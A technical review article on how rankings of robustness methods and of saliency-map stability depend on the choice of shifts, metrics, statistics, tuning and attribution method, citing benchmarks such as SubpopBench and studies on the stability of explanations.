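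The StreetView results also show that including more shifts can leave worst-shift accuracy unchanged. The baseline's error was 27.2% on ordinary test images, at most 28.6% with the old camera or in earlier years, and 56.7% in France. France was by far the hardest test set for the other methods too, so worst-shift accuracy over these four test sets is the same as accuracy in France.

Results on artificial shifts can still predict results on natural shifts of the same kind fairly well. Every type of method that helped on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 artificial corruptions to ImageNet photographs, also helped on 1,000 real blurry photographs. But pretraining on ten times as much labelled data, which helped on both sets, raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by only 1.1 points. Hendrycks and colleagues found no method that improved robustness on every kind of shift.

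### The mean and the minimum can disagree

Even with a fixed list of shifts, the ranking depends on how the experimenter summarises the scores. DeepFashion Remixed, another of the new collections, contains photographs of clothing. Its eight test sets change the size of the garment, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom. The scores are mean average precision, a measure for images with several correct labels, and range from 0 to 100.

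| Arm | Mean over eight shifts | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.1 | 39.4 |
| Speckle noise | 55.8 | 38.4 |
| DeepAugment | 56.3 | 38.3 |
| Random erasing | 56.4 | 39.9 |
| Style transfer | 57.1 | 37.6 |
| AugMix | 57.3 | 39.4 |

Style transfer ranks second by the mean and last by the minimum, because it improved most of the eight scores but did worse on small garments, the hardest case for every arm. The baseline moves from last by the mean to joint second by the minimum. The gaps in the right-hand column are small, so another training run might change some of the ranks there.

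The mean suits a developer who knows roughly how often each shift will occur and can weight the list accordingly, while the minimum suits one who can't predict which shift will occur, or for whom one bad failure outweighs several small gains. The mean also depends more on how many similar shifts the list contains. If a list contains four kinds of noise and one kind of fog, a method that helps only with noise does well on the mean. Adding a fifth, equally hard kind of noise would raise that method's mean further relative to other methods but leave its true minimum unchanged.

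Some researchers also score the spread of accuracies across shifts. Dai and Berleant (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, tested networks on 69 image sets of 500 images each, one clean and the rest altered by noise, rotation or both. They reported the minimum, mean and maximum accuracy and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). When they trained ResNet-50 on corrupted images, the coefficient of variation tended to improve while the minimum, mean and maximum fell. A low spread alone is weak evidence of robustness, since a classifier that guesses among ten classes gets about 10% under every shift and so has almost no spread.

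### A slightly stronger shift can change the winner

Most shifts also have a strength, and the experimenter has to choose it. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added noise to handwritten digits in ten steps. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, each step added 0.08 to the standard deviation of the noise. They trained networks on clean digits and the mildest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 specialised methods. For each method they trained 20 models with different settings and random starting weights, picked the three that did best at level 4, and followed those three to higher levels. These are some of their average accuracies:

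| Method | Small network, level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | ResNet-50, level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.7% | 57.7% | 35.7% | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% | 85.4% | 49.2% | 26.6% |
| CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% | 78.8% | 50.6% | 30.5% |

A benchmark that stopped at level 4 would miss differences between methods that appear by level 6. On the small network, CAD is just ahead of Mixup at level 4 but more than 10 points behind at level 6. On ResNet-50, ordinary training and spectral decoupling look equally good at level 4 but are 22 points apart at level 6.

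The choice of network matters at least as much. For the nine methods Li and colleagues list at level 4, the rankings on the small network and on ResNet-50 have a tau of about −0.39. Moving from the small network to ResNet-50, CAD drops from first place to eighth, and ordinary training rises from eighth to second. CAD's place on ResNet-50 is very uncertain, because its accuracy varied by almost 20 points among the selected models.

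Li and colleagues used Grad-CAM to investigate why the methods diverge, comparing an ordinary network with one trained with CAD. On the example digits, the ordinary network relied on small local details, while the CAD network relied more on the overall shape. Noise destroys local details first, so a network that relies on them could look robust up to some noise threshold and then fail quickly. This explanation fits the steep falls in the table, but a few example images are weak evidence for it.

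A test of worst-shift accuracy needs several shift strengths, because a model that survives strong shifts may still do poorly on mild ones. Networks trained on clean digits plus heavily noisy ones also handled milder noise. But networks trained on the largest rotations could be less accurate under small rotations than networks trained only on upright digits. With photographs altered to look like low-light pictures, training on the strongest shift lowered accuracy on mild shifts and even on clean images. For such models, accuracy might be lowest in the middle of the range.

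### Worst-group accuracy can conflict with other worst-case scores

The list can also consist of subgroups. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SubpopBench, which compares 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, using more than 10,000 trained models. The paper sorts the datasets by their main problem: a spurious feature correlates with the label, one class is rare, some attribute of the inputs is rare, or the test data contain attributes that never occur in training.

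The methods helped with spurious features and rare classes, but helped little or not at all with the other two problems. Here are the worst-group accuracies of three approaches on four of the datasets, without subgroup labels for training or validation. DFR keeps an ordinary network's features and retrains only the classifier on top of them.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
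| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 73.1% | 89.0% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7% | 74.7% | 75.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.6% | 67.4% | 67.1% |
| Living17 (unseen subtypes of animals) | 27.7% | 31.1% | 26.3% |

The task in both chest X-ray datasets is to detect whether an image shows any abnormality, yet the specialised methods gain more than 30 points on CheXpert and lose slightly on MIMIC-CXR. Averaged over all 12 datasets, DFR leads ordinary training by 66.2% to 59.9%. That lead would be considerably smaller with more datasets like MIMIC-CXR and fewer like CheXpert.

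In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues trained the features in the ordinary way and rebalanced the data only for the classifier on top. Worst-group accuracy rose by 8.1 points on datasets with spurious features and by 11.9 points on those with rare classes. It did not change on datasets with rare attributes, and it fell by 0.4 points on those with attributes not seen in training. These results suggest that rebalancing can change how much weight the classifier gives to a feature but can't add a feature that the network never learned.

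Models with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have lower worst-case precision, which is the lowest precision of any class. A class's precision is the share of the inputs assigned to it that belong to it. Accuracy on a test set with equal-sized groups, by contrast, rose with worst-group accuracy.

A hypothetical screening test shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill. One classifier flags 60 of the ill and 45 of the healthy, so its accuracy is 60% on the ill and 95% on the healthy, and 57% of the patients it flags are ill. A second flags 85 of the ill and 135 of the healthy, so its accuracy is 85% on both groups, but only 39% of the patients it flags are ill. The second classifier's worst-group accuracy is 25 points higher and its precision is 18 points lower, and it might be the same network with a lower threshold for flagging patients.

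Yang and colleagues call the trade-off fundamental, which seems too strong. A classifier that flagged 90 of the ill and 45 of the healthy would beat the first on both scores, with 90% worst-group accuracy and 67% precision. The negative correlation holds among the models that current methods produce, many of which gain accuracy in rare groups by predicting the rare class more often. That is still a serious problem for anyone who ranks those methods by worst-group accuracy alone.

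### No method wins everywhere in recent tests

More recent experiments have not found a general winner either. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) puts five techniques into one training program to compare them alone and in every combination. One technique adds random noise to the inputs, and another, Mixup, blends pairs of examples and their labels. W-DRO trains on small worst-case changes found with PGD, much like mild adversarial training. Label smoothing makes the target probabilities less extreme, and loss tilting gives high-loss examples more or less weight.

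They tested these on photographs with 19 kinds of corruption (CIFAR-10-C) and on a language task in which a model predicts which of two chatbot replies people preferred. There, they trained on comparisons about helpfulness and tested on comparisons about harmlessness. They measured the error rate and the calibration error, which is the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The table shows results under shift after tuning on unshifted data, and lower is better.

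| Technique | Image error | Image calibration error | Preference error | Preference calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 25.1% | 0.159 | 49.0% | 0.081 |
| Input noise | 25.0% | 0.159 | 38.8% | 0.047 |
| Mixup | 23.0% | 0.107 | 46.1% | 0.029 |
| W-DRO | 19.5% | 0.116 | 40.1% | 0.044 |
| Loss tilting | 26.0% | 0.142 | 49.2% | 0.071 |
| Label smoothing | 25.8% | 0.140 | 48.0% | 0.067 |

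W-DRO has the lowest image error, input noise has the lowest preference error, and Mixup has the lowest calibration error on both tasks. Input noise made no real difference on the image task.

The average over 19 corruptions also hides reversals. Hanselle and colleagues compared the 16 combinations that include W-DRO with the 16 that do not. W-DRO lowered the error on 15 corruptions but raised it by 6.2 points on reduced contrast and 2.6 points on fog. Testing on only those two corruptions would therefore favor leaving W-DRO out. Both increases remained significant after correction for the 95 comparisons in the analysis.

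Combining techniques lowered the average error on the corrupted images. When each combination's settings were chosen on unshifted data, the error was 24.8% for ordinary training, 20.8% for W-DRO alone, and 15.7% for W-DRO with Mixup and label smoothing. Adding the other two techniques to those three raised the error slightly, to 16.3%.

The best combination depended on the shift and on the target metric. The combination with the lowest error included W-DRO for most corruptions, but the other techniques in it varied. Label smoothing and loss tilting appeared more often in the combinations with the lowest calibration error. Even for a single corruption, the combination with the lowest error often differed from the one with the lowest calibration error. W-DRO and Mixup are good techniques to try first on corrupted photographs, but these results don't support using a fixed combination for other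 tasks.

### Noise lowers the minimum

All the scores so far are estimates from a limited number of test images. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test set has n independent images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The pneumonia test set in MedMNIST, a widely used collection of small medical images, has 624 images, according to *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (Claßen, Sourget and colleagues, 2026). At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 1.2 points. A gap of half a point is about three images. If we tested two models with true accuracies of 90% and 90.5% on separate sets of this size, the worse model would score higher nearly 40% of the time.

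A minimum has an additional problem, which is that noise pulls it down. Take two shifts under which a model has the same true accuracy, and call the measured accuracies a and b. Then

min(a, b) = (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2

The first term is right on average. The second is positive when the measurements differ and zero otherwise, so the minimum is too low on average. This bias grows with the number of shifts, because each added shift is another chance of an unlucky sample. The table assumes a true accuracy of 80% under every shift and a separate set of 624 images for each.

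| Shifts on the list | Expected lowest measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 2 | 79.1% |
| 5 | 78.1% |
| 10 | 77.5% |
| 20 | 77.0% |

The bias is smaller when the experimenter applies every shift to the same images, as is usual with artificial corruptions, because the accuracy estimates then share some of their sampling error. If the test set happens to contain many hard images, all the accuracies fall together and the differences between them do not grow. When the errors of any two estimates have a correlation r, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = 0.75 it is half as large, and the expected minimum over five shifts is about 79.1% instead of 78.1%. The shared error remains, but it does not bias the minimum downwards.

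This bias can change the ranking because it differs between methods. Suppose method X has a true accuracy of 80% under each of five shifts, while Y has 79% under one and 90% under the other four. X's true worst-shift accuracy is one point higher than Y's. With separate test images for each shift, however, X's measured minimum averages 78.1%, while Y's averages 79.0% because the same shift is almost always its lowest. The measured ranking is therefore more likely to be wrong than right. The bias is largest for methods that even out accuracy across shifts, which robustness methods are often meant to do.

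One remedy is to split the test images in half, find the worst shift on one half and report accuracy under that shift on the other. This removes the downward bias. The reported accuracy can be a little too high, because the shift chosen on the first half may not be the true worst, and it is noisier because it uses fewer images.

### Seeds, tuning and stopping

More test images remove only one source of noise. Another is the seed, a number that sets the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Different seeds produce different models. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues drew attention to underspecification, their term for when one training procedure produces models that are equally accurate on ordinary test data but behave differently under stress tests. Ordinary test accuracy can't be used to distinguish these models, so which one a developer gets depends on chance.

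On the noisy digits, the three ResNet-50 models with ordinary training had a spread of 0.3 points at noise level 4, 5.5 points at level 5 and 14.6 points at level 6. They differed in their settings as well as their seeds, so seeds alone may not account for all of this spread. But when Hanselle and colleagues repeated six arms with five seeds each on the corrupted photographs, the standard deviation of the error rate was at most 0.4 points. This error rate is an average over 19 corruptions, which hides much of the variation that would show up in accuracy on the worst corruption.

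Unequal tuning can create a gap between two equally good methods. Suppose each method's true accuracy varies across settings with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 16 random settings of a new method will be about 1.8 points above that method's average. If the baseline gets only one try, the new method will score about 1.8 points higher on average.

The DomainBed benchmark (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) became a model for fairer comparisons. SubpopBench follows its approach by giving every method a random search of 16 trials, choosing the best settings on validation data, and repeating training with three seeds. Li and colleagues cite DomainBed among several studies suggesting that most specialised methods improve very little on ordinary training under shift.

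Giving each method the same number of trials is not enough if the validation data favour the wrong settings. Hanselle and colleagues compared three selection rules like DomainBed's. The first uses clean validation images. The second uses three groups of corruptions, with a fourth kept for testing. The third uses separate images with the same corruptions as the test images, which makes it an oracle, because developers rarely have labelled examples of a shift in advance.

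W-DRO tuned on clean images had an error of 19.5% under corruption. When clean accuracy was also used to choose the technique, the average error was 24.4%, because clean accuracy didn't identify W-DRO as the best choice. Using other corruptions to choose lowered the error to 16.7%, and the oracle reached 14.0%. When combinations of techniques were also allowed, choosing on other corruptions beat choosing on clean images in 10 of 12 comparisons. On noise corruptions, the error over three repetitions of the experiment ranged from 35.8% to 49.3% when choosing on clean images, and from 19.5% to 23.7% when choosing on other corruptions.

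The ranking can also depend on when researchers stop training. Yang and colleagues found that, on average across six datasets, stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the best possible stopping point. Stopping at the highest accuracy for the worst class lost 1.8 points. DFR beats ordinary training by only 6.3 points across SubpopBench, so if two papers use different stopping rules, the rules can easily affect the results more than the methods do.

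Training length can nearly reverse a ranking. In a pilot study with 25% wrong labels, Hanselle and colleagues ranked several settings of ordinary training, label smoothing and Mixup after 20 passes through the data and again after 180. The rank correlation between the two orders was −0.8. Mixup's lead over ordinary training grew from 1.8 points at 60 passes to 7.2 at 180, but much of the larger gap came from continuing ordinary training past its best point. When they used validation data to choose the length of each run, the lead was only 1.9 points.

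### Testing whether a reversal is real

In a reversal, method A beats B on one score and B beats A on the other. Both gaps have to be larger than noise can explain, and a huge gap under shift does not make up for a doubtful one on clean data. If only the gap under shift is larger than noise can explain, the finding is that B is better under shift and about as good on clean data, so the scores do not conflict.

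Before training anything, the experimenter should write down the shifts and their strengths, the score, the number of tuning trials, the stopping rule and the number of seeds. Otherwise it is too easy to keep the list of shifts on which a favoured method wins. Chance also produces striking patterns in small tables. With four arms, two unrelated scores have a one-in-24 chance of ranking the arms in exactly opposite orders. Three unrelated scores give three pairs to compare, which raises the chance of at least one full reversal to about 12%.

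The best way to compare two fixed models is to test both on the same images and count only those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be the correct one on any such image. Suppose model A leads model B by three images out of 624, with only A correct on 13 and only B correct on 10. A split at least this uneven happens by chance about 68% of the time. Even if only A were correct on three images and only B on none, the probability would be 25%. Getting below the usual 5% threshold requires at least six images where only A is correct and none where only B is, so on 624 images a gap of less than about one percentage point can't be statistically significant by this test.

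That test applies to two particular models, while a claim about methods needs several seeds for each method. Hanselle and colleagues used three seeds on Waterbirds to test a version of group DRO with adjustable strength. An intermediate strength beat the weakest setting, which amounts to ordinary training, by 6.2 points in worst-group accuracy, and it beat full group DRO by 2.7 points. A Welch test, which compares two averages while allowing for different amounts of scatter, gave p-values of 0.02 for the first difference and 0.14 for the second. The first is probably real, but the second could well be due to the choice of seeds.

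Large gaps can be uncertain too. Spectral decoupling leads ordinary training by 22 points at noise level 6, but the scatters among three models each are 6.0 and 14.6 points. If these are standard deviations and the models count as independent repeats, the same test gives a p-value of roughly 0.1. More seeds would reduce the uncertainty, but more test images would have almost no effect because nearly all of it comes from training. For a half-point gap in clean accuracy between two stable networks, most of the uncertainty often comes from the test sample, so more images would help and more seeds would not help much.

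When there are many arms or shifts, some gaps will pass a 5% test by luck. Holm's procedure, which Hanselle and colleagues applied to their 95 effects, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 5% divided by 95, the next below 5% divided by 94, and so on until one fails. This keeps the probability of any false finding at 5% or less.

A bootstrap can measure the uncertainty in the ranks directly. The experimenter draws a new test set of the same size from the existing images, with replacement, and resamples the seeds for each arm in the same way. Every arm and every artificial shift must use the same draw of images, so that chance effects common to all of them cancel out. The experimenter then recomputes each score, ranks the arms, and repeats the procedure several thousand times. An arm might come first in 55% of the draws and third or lower in 20%, which is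 more informative than reporting only that it ranked first. Worst-shift accuracy requires some caution because resampling adds noise, which pushes the minimum down a second time.

Ranks should also appear next to the scores, because networks with nearly equal scores can rank far apart. Claßen and colleagues compared pretraining datasets rather than robustness methods, but the same problem applies. On a breast ultrasound task with 156 test images, one pretraining dataset ranked second by accuracy and eleventh by AUROC, which measures how well a model's scores separate the two classes. On a blood cell task, every network had an AUROC of at least 0.99, so the whole ranking depended on differences in the third decimal place.

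## What makes a saliency map stable?

To score a saliency map's stability, an experimenter has to choose how to compute the map, how to change the input, and how to measure the difference between the maps before and after the change. Each choice can change how the models rank, even with enough test images and seeds to make chance differences small.

### Measures of stability

Let A be the map of an image x, and A′ the map of a slightly changed copy x′ for the same class. The Pearson correlation compares how far each pixel lies above or below the average of its own map:

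correlation = Σ(Aᵢ − mean A)(A′ᵢ − mean A′) / √(Σ(Aᵢ − mean A)² · Σ(A′ᵢ − mean A′)²)

The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the pixels' ranks, so only their order of importance counts. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the maps in small windows and averages the results:

SSIM = (2μμ′ + c₁)(2κ + c₂) / ((μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂))

Here μ and μ′ are the average values of the two maps in the window, σ² and σ′² are their variances, κ is their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Top-k overlap looks only at the k highest-scoring pixels of each map:

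top-k overlap = pixels in both top-k sets / pixels in at least one of them

*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) averages SSIM, Spearman correlation (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) and top-k overlap into one score, with k set to 100. Each map has 150,528 values, one for each colour channel of each pixel, so the overlap depends on fewer than 0.1% of them.

Other measures look for the largest change in the map that a small perturbation δ can produce, so lower values mean more stability. Yeh and colleagues introduced the first of these two in 2019:

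maximum sensitivity = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ‖A(x + δ) − A(x)‖

local Lipschitz estimate = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ‖A(x + δ) − A(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

Nobody can try every perturbation δ, so software usually tries some random ones and keeps the worst result. This can underestimate the worst case, because random perturbations may miss the most damaging direction.

In 2022, Agarwal and colleagues proposed relative stability, which uses proportional changes:

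relative input stability = max over nearby x′ of ‖(A − A′)/A‖ / ‖(x − x′)/x‖

The divisions inside the norms are pixel by pixel, and x′ must have the same predicted class as x. One variant divides instead by the relative change in the network's internal features, and another by the change in its class scores.

A map of four pixels is enough to make these measures disagree. Suppose the original map is (8, 4, 2, 0).

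| Changed map | Pearson | Spearman | Top-1 overlap | Distance between maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1 | 4.6 |
| (4, 8, 2, 0) | 0.54 | 0.8 | 0 | 5.7 |
| (8, 0, 2, 4) | 0.54 | 0.2 | 1 | 5.7 |

The second and third changes have the same Pearson correlation and the same distance, but Spearman correlation is higher for the second and top-1 overlap is higher for the third. Halving every value, as in the first row, doesn't affect either correlation but produces a large distance.

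Maximum sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate depend on the scale of the map. Dividing all of a network's class scores by 10 doesn't change the order of the classes or the pattern of the gradient map, but it reduces both measures to a tenth. Higher confidence can also shrink the map when it shows the gradient of a probability instead of a class score. In a two-class network, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the log odds, so raising p from 90% to 99% shrinks the map to about a ninth if the log-odds gradient stays the same.

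The correlations and top-k overlap ignore scale. SSIM depends on it, but Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar first rescale every map to run from 0 to 1. Relative stability also ignores the scale of the map, though the variant that divides by the change in class scores depends on the scale of those scores. Relative stability works poorly for pixels near zero. In the last row of the table, one pixel goes from 0 to 4, which is an infinite proportional change unless the software sets a floor.

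Measuring a saliency map's stability cannot show whether the map is useful. A procedure that draws the same bright disc in the middle of every image is perfectly stable but explains nothing. A blank map is just as stable, though its correlation is undefined because its values do not vary. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge this limitation of their own score, noting that an attribution method could be perfectly stable while always highlighting irrelevant features.

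### Slope and curvature

A model's prediction can stay almost still while its gradient map changes a lot, because the two depend on different properties of the model. For a class score f and a small perturbation δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ

∇f(x + δ) ≈ ∇f(x) + H(x)δ

The gradient ∇f is the list of slopes, one for each pixel. H is the table of second derivatives, which measure curvature, or how fast those slopes change. A small change δ in the input changes the prediction by about ∇f·δ and the map by about Hδ. The pattern of the map is stable only if Hδ is small compared with ∇f.

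Take a model with two inputs:

f = a·x₁ + (h/2)·x₂²

Its gradient is (a, h·x₂), where a is the slope along x₁ and h is the curvature along x₂. The table gives the cosine similarity between the maps at x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 0.5. Cosine similarity is like the Pearson correlation but without subtracting the averages.

| a | h | Map before | Map after | Cosine similarity | Distance between maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
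| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | (0.25, 0) | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | (0.25, 0) | (0.25, 0.125) | 0.89 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.25 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.125) | 0.99 | 0.125 |

The second model is flatter than the first. Its output changes a quarter as much as the first model's when x₁ changes, and by the same amount when x₂ changes. Yet its map is less stable by cosine similarity, because the same change in the gradient is large compared with its smaller gradient. A training method that reduces slope more than curvature can therefore make predictions more robust and maps less stable.

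The distance between the maps is the same for the first two models, so they would be equally stable under a distance-based measure. The third model is the first one divided by four. Its pattern is no more stable than the first model's, but the distance between its maps is a quarter as large.

Most image networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive signals unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The class score of such a network is therefore made of flat pieces that meet at kinks, unlike the smooth curve in this example. Within one piece the slope is constant, so the gradient map does not change. At a kink the output is continuous but the slope jumps.

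For example, let f = x₁ + ReLU(x₂) and move x₂ from −0.01 to 0.01. The output rises by only 0.01, but the gradient map changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1), a cosine similarity of 0.71. The ratio in the local Lipschitz estimate is 1/0.02, or 50, and a step across the kink one-tenth as long would give 500. The estimate can therefore depend heavily on how close an image is to a kink. A large network has many kinks, and crossing many small ones changes the map much as curvature does.

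Grad-CAM averages the gradients over a coarse grid before using them, so some of these jumps cancel out. It was the most stable of the four attribution methods that Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compared, on all three of their datasets. Its blurriness also helped because they compared the maps of rotated and shifted images without realigning them. Rotations and shifts disturbed the maps much more than changes in brightness did. A detailed map that followed an object exactly through a 20-pixel shift would lose most of its top-100 overlap, so low stability under a shift can mean that the map correctly followed the object. The same shift moves the highlighted region of a Grad-CAM map by less than one cell of its 7 by 7 grid, because each cell is 32 pixels wide in their images.

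### Attacks on maps and sanity checks

In 2019, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that someone could deliberately change a saliency map without changing the prediction. They searched for small changes to an image that pushed the most important pixels out of the top k. In a related attack published the same year, Dombrowski and colleagues could steer the map towards a picture of their choice. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Robustness* that such attacks commonly search near an image for another one with the same predicted class but a very different map.

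The two-input model shows why this is possible. Moving x₂ from 0 to 0.5 with h = 1 raises the output by 0.125. An attacker can cancel that rise by lowering x₁ by 0.125/a, which doesn't affect the gradient. The output is then unchanged, but the map is different. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so holding one class score fixed leaves the attacker 150,527 directions to search, and the model may be curved along many of them. Dombrowski and colleagues attributed the maps' vulnerability to this geometry and made them harder to manipulate by replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation.

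These attacks search for the worst perturbation, so they reveal little about how much a map changes under ordinary noise. They also test the model and the attribution method together, so a successful attack does not show which of the two made the map unstable.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested for the opposite problem, maps that stay the same when they should change. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones in one sanity check and trained the network on random labels in another. A map that looks the same afterwards cannot be explaining what the network learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals as it works backwards through the network, failed. Its maps outlined whatever was in the image, much as an edge detector would.

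The outlines of objects usually survive a little noise, so an attribution method that mostly traces outlines can score well on stability whatever the model has learned. Such a method would also hide real differences between training arms. Critics of the sanity checks used to detect this problem include Binder and colleagues, who in 2023 described shortcomings of checks that randomise a network from its top layer down.

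### Is stability a property of the model?

If stability depended only on the model, every reasonable attribution method would rank models in the same order. Elangovan and Ting (2026) tested this in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, using three networks that sorted chest X-rays into five classes, all with an AUROC above 0.99.

They compared each network's maps for unperturbed images at two stages of training. The first was after epoch 8 (the eighth pass through the data), when only the last layer had been trained on X-rays, and the second was after epoch 19, when the whole network had been. They used only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages.

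They computed the maps with two variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each cell of each grid by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ uses higher-order derivatives to give each grid a single weight. The main measure was the overlap between the regions where the two maps exceeded 20% of their full range, calculated as the area in both regions divided by the area in at least one. The table also shows the Pearson correlation.

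| Network | LayerCAM overlap | Grad-CAM++ overlap | LayerCAM correlation | Grad-CAM++ correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

Only the top two networks swap places between the two overlap columns, so the change is not the complete reversal that Elangovan and Ting describe. ResNet50V2 is last in both, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.33.

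Even that swap is sensitive to how the classes are weighted. The averages in the table give rare classes extra weight, so tuberculosis accounts for 53% of each figure despite making up 4.2% of the test images. An appendix puts InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM at 0.019 instead of 0.078 and describes the effect as negligible. The appendix probably leaves out the extra weight, because weighting the classes by their share of the test images gives almost the same figure. With that weighting, DenseNet201's lead under Grad-CAM++ grows from 0.047 to about 0.127, so the two networks are nearly tied under LayerCAM and clearly apart under Grad-CAM++. When the five classes are considered separately, the most stable network changes between attribution methods only for pneumonia.

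The similarity measure had a larger effect than the attribution method. Under both LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, correlation ranks the three networks in the opposite order to overlap (tau = −1). ResNet50V2 is the least stable network by overlap and the most stable by correlation.

One possible reason is the size of the highlighted regions. Two unrelated regions that each cover a share q of the image have an expected overlap of about

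q² / (2q − q²) = q / (2 − q)

If q is 87.5%, this is 0.78, as high as InceptionV3's score under LayerCAM. A network whose maps exceed the threshold almost everywhere could therefore have a high overlap even if their pattern had changed completely. Elangovan and Ting do not report the average size of the regions, so it is a guess that InceptionV3 is such a network, but its correlation of only 0.22 would fit.

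The experiment measures how saliency maps change during fine-tuning, not how they change when the input does. Fine-tuning is supposed to change a network, and some networks had more to learn. At epoch 8, InceptionV3 had an F1 score of 0.767 (F1 combines precision with the share of true cases found), against 0.935 for DenseNet201. A map that changes while a classifier improves may be a better map. Every comparison passed a significance test across images, but a second training run of each network might give a different order.

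Elangovan and Ting argue that developers have no accepted rule for picking the attribution method best suited to a task. They accept claims about stability under a single named method and object only to presenting them as claims about stability in general. For training arms that share an architecture, naming one method is a reasonable start, but testing a second would show whether the ranking depends on the choice of method.

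They also propose a combined score, equal to a network's average stability minus its variance across attribution methods. Calculated from the table, the score is 0.706 for InceptionV3 and 0.694 for DenseNet201. The paper reports 0.675 and 0.736, which closely match averages without the extra class weights. Subtracting the variance hardly changes the score in either case, since InceptionV3's stability drops by 0.134 between methods, which is a variance of only 0.0045.

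### Attribution methods change places too

A much larger benchmark confirms that the choice of measure can reorder a comparison, although it ranks attribution methods rather than models. In 2024, Klein, Lüth and colleagues, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, tested 17 attribution methods with 20 measures, six of them for stability. For images they used three networks and three datasets. These are the ranks of five methods, with 1 as the most stable:

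| Attribution method | Local Lipschitz | Maximum sensitivity | Continuity | Relative input | Relative output | Relative features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 9 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain gradient | 7 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |

Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Expected Gradients uses a random sample of starting points instead. Continuity measures the largest change in a saliency map between nearby inputs.

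Integrated Gradients ranks first on the local Lipschitz estimate and eleventh on relative input stability. Across all 17 methods, those two measures order 70 pairs the same way and 66 the opposite way, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.03. The local Lipschitz estimate and maximum sensitivity have a tau of 0.84. Scale may explain part of this difference, since the two measures that agree both use the absolute distance between maps, while relative input stability divides by the map.

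Klein and colleagues average each method's ranks across the measures, which puts Expected Gradients first. The three relative measures give nearly identical ranks, so this average counts almost the same evidence three times. If they counted as one measure, Expected Gradients would still come first, but by a much smaller margin. Guided backpropagation, which failed the sanity checks, would rise from seventh to second.

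Randomness in the attribution method can also look like instability. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which explain a prediction by hiding random parts of the image and fitting a simple model to the results, were last or nearly last on five of the six measures. Klein and colleagues used only 10 random samples per map for both methods, so two maps of the same image could differ noticeably. The low ranks may partly reflect the small number of samples.

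Their rankings of attribution methods usually carried over from one network or dataset to another. Duan, Li and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion the same year in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, using Meta-Rank, a benchmark of eight attribution methods. They measured faithfulness instead of stability, deleting the pixels that a map marked as most or least important and recording how quickly the network's accuracy fell. They called two rankings strongly correlated if their Spearman correlation was above 0.8.

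| What changed between the two rankings | Strongly correlated |
|---|---|
| Network | 2 of 18 comparisons |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 comparisons |
| Deleting the most or the least important pixels first | 0 of 9 comparisons |

The threshold is strict for eight methods. Swapping two methods three places apart lowers the correlation to 0.79, even if all the others keep their ranks. Many of the comparisons that missed the threshold were still moderately correlated, so the results show unreliable rankings more than reversed ones. Unreliable rankings are a problem for anyone who wants to choose the most faithful attribution method on one network and use it to measure stability on another.

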